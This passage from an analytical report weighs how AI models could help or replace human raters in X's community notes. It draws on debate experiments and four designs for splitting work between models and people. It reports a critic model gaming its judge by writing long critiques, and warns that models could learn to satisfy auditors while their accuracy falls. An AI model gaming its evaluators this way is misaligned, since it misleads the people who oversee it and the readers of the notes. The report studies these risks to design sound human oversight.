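A larger experiment gives weaker support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several tests, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only about 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly above 50%.

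Pooling people's votes after a debate and weighting them by confidence helped more, and the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing, which is some support for having raters judge notes separately.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on sentences their AI was unsure about. A single round of debate brought no improvement. Only a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly raised overall accuracy. People who saw the list were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people working alone. The list helped when the AI's verdict was correct and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong.

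Seeing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made people more accurate when the AI was right, but it also led them to accept its mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. *Beyond the Crowd* warns of the same kind of over-trust and recommends requiring people to inspect specific pieces of evidence before they approve a note.

As raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The list of evidence then no longer helped them, and the version that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. X's regular raters have had plenty of practice, so X should test any assistant on them as well as on newcomers.

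Debate also takes longer than ordinary rating. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged 11 minutes, about the time needed for seven ratings if each takes a minute and a half, as the R Street Institute assumes. X could reserve debates for notes close to the display threshold, but a gain of seven points would probably not resolve a deadlock like the one over the Los Angeles vote count.

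A critic may be more useful during training, when it takes none of the raters' time. Kenton and colleagues added a model that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though the critiques lost some detail. A critic trained to persuade X's raters would need similar checks.

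### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate every draft | People see everything the models write | Ratings per note, and so many verdicts | Expert checks of shown notes, and counts of ratings from each side |
| Models screen drafts and people decide | People's veto, and most of their time | Good drafts that the models discard | Expert checks of shown notes, and human ratings of randomly chosen discards |
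| Models rate and people audit a random sample | An estimate of how often the models are wrong | People's veto over most notes | Expert verdicts on the sample, broken down by subject and political side |
| Models rate alone | Speed and low cost | Any human check on what readers see | Tests on claims that outside evidence has settled |

If people rated every draft, a model could not screen out good notes before people saw them, but there would be far more notes to rate. Based on the vaccine data, notes on hard claims would probably be the first to go unrated. Raters would still approve some notes with poor sources, so even this design needs expert checks.

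In X's present design, models screen drafts and people decide on the rest. This design needs the check suggested earlier, in which people rate a random sample of the discarded drafts. Having people rate only the drafts that models judge with low confidence would not be enough, because a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

If models rate notes, people could audit a random sample of the models' decisions. Suppose experts check 400 shown notes and find serious errors in 5%. The true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%, which is precise enough to notice a large change. But if only 2% of notes concern elections, the sample will contain about eight election notes, so the audit would need extra notes on contested subjects. The results should also stay out of the models' training, or the models may learn to satisfy the auditors. Ordinary raters could not do the whole audit,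 because they may miss the same errors as the models.

This design also gives up the main argument for community notes, that people with different views decide what appears. As the simulated crowds suggested, models with assigned views are a poor substitute. Rahman and colleagues did find that, after a debate, GPT-4o with a profile based on one of the human judges judged claims more accurately than people did (78.5% against 70.1%). But Carro and colleagues found that debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when they gave it a false belief about the topic. Without assigned beliefs, debate helped GPT-5.2 but made Gemma 3, a small open model, much worse. Panels of copies of one model also tended to drift towards the majority view, whether or not it was right. Current models may judge better than the ones tested.

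If models rated alone, their approval could rise while accuracy fell, as in the mathematics experiment, and X would have no human ratings to reveal it. To test for this, X would need a regular supply of claims settled by outside evidence, such as certified vote counts or published court records. It would have to give the models only the information available when each post appeared, and use events too recent to be in their training data. Even then, the test would miss the many disputed posts that are never settled.
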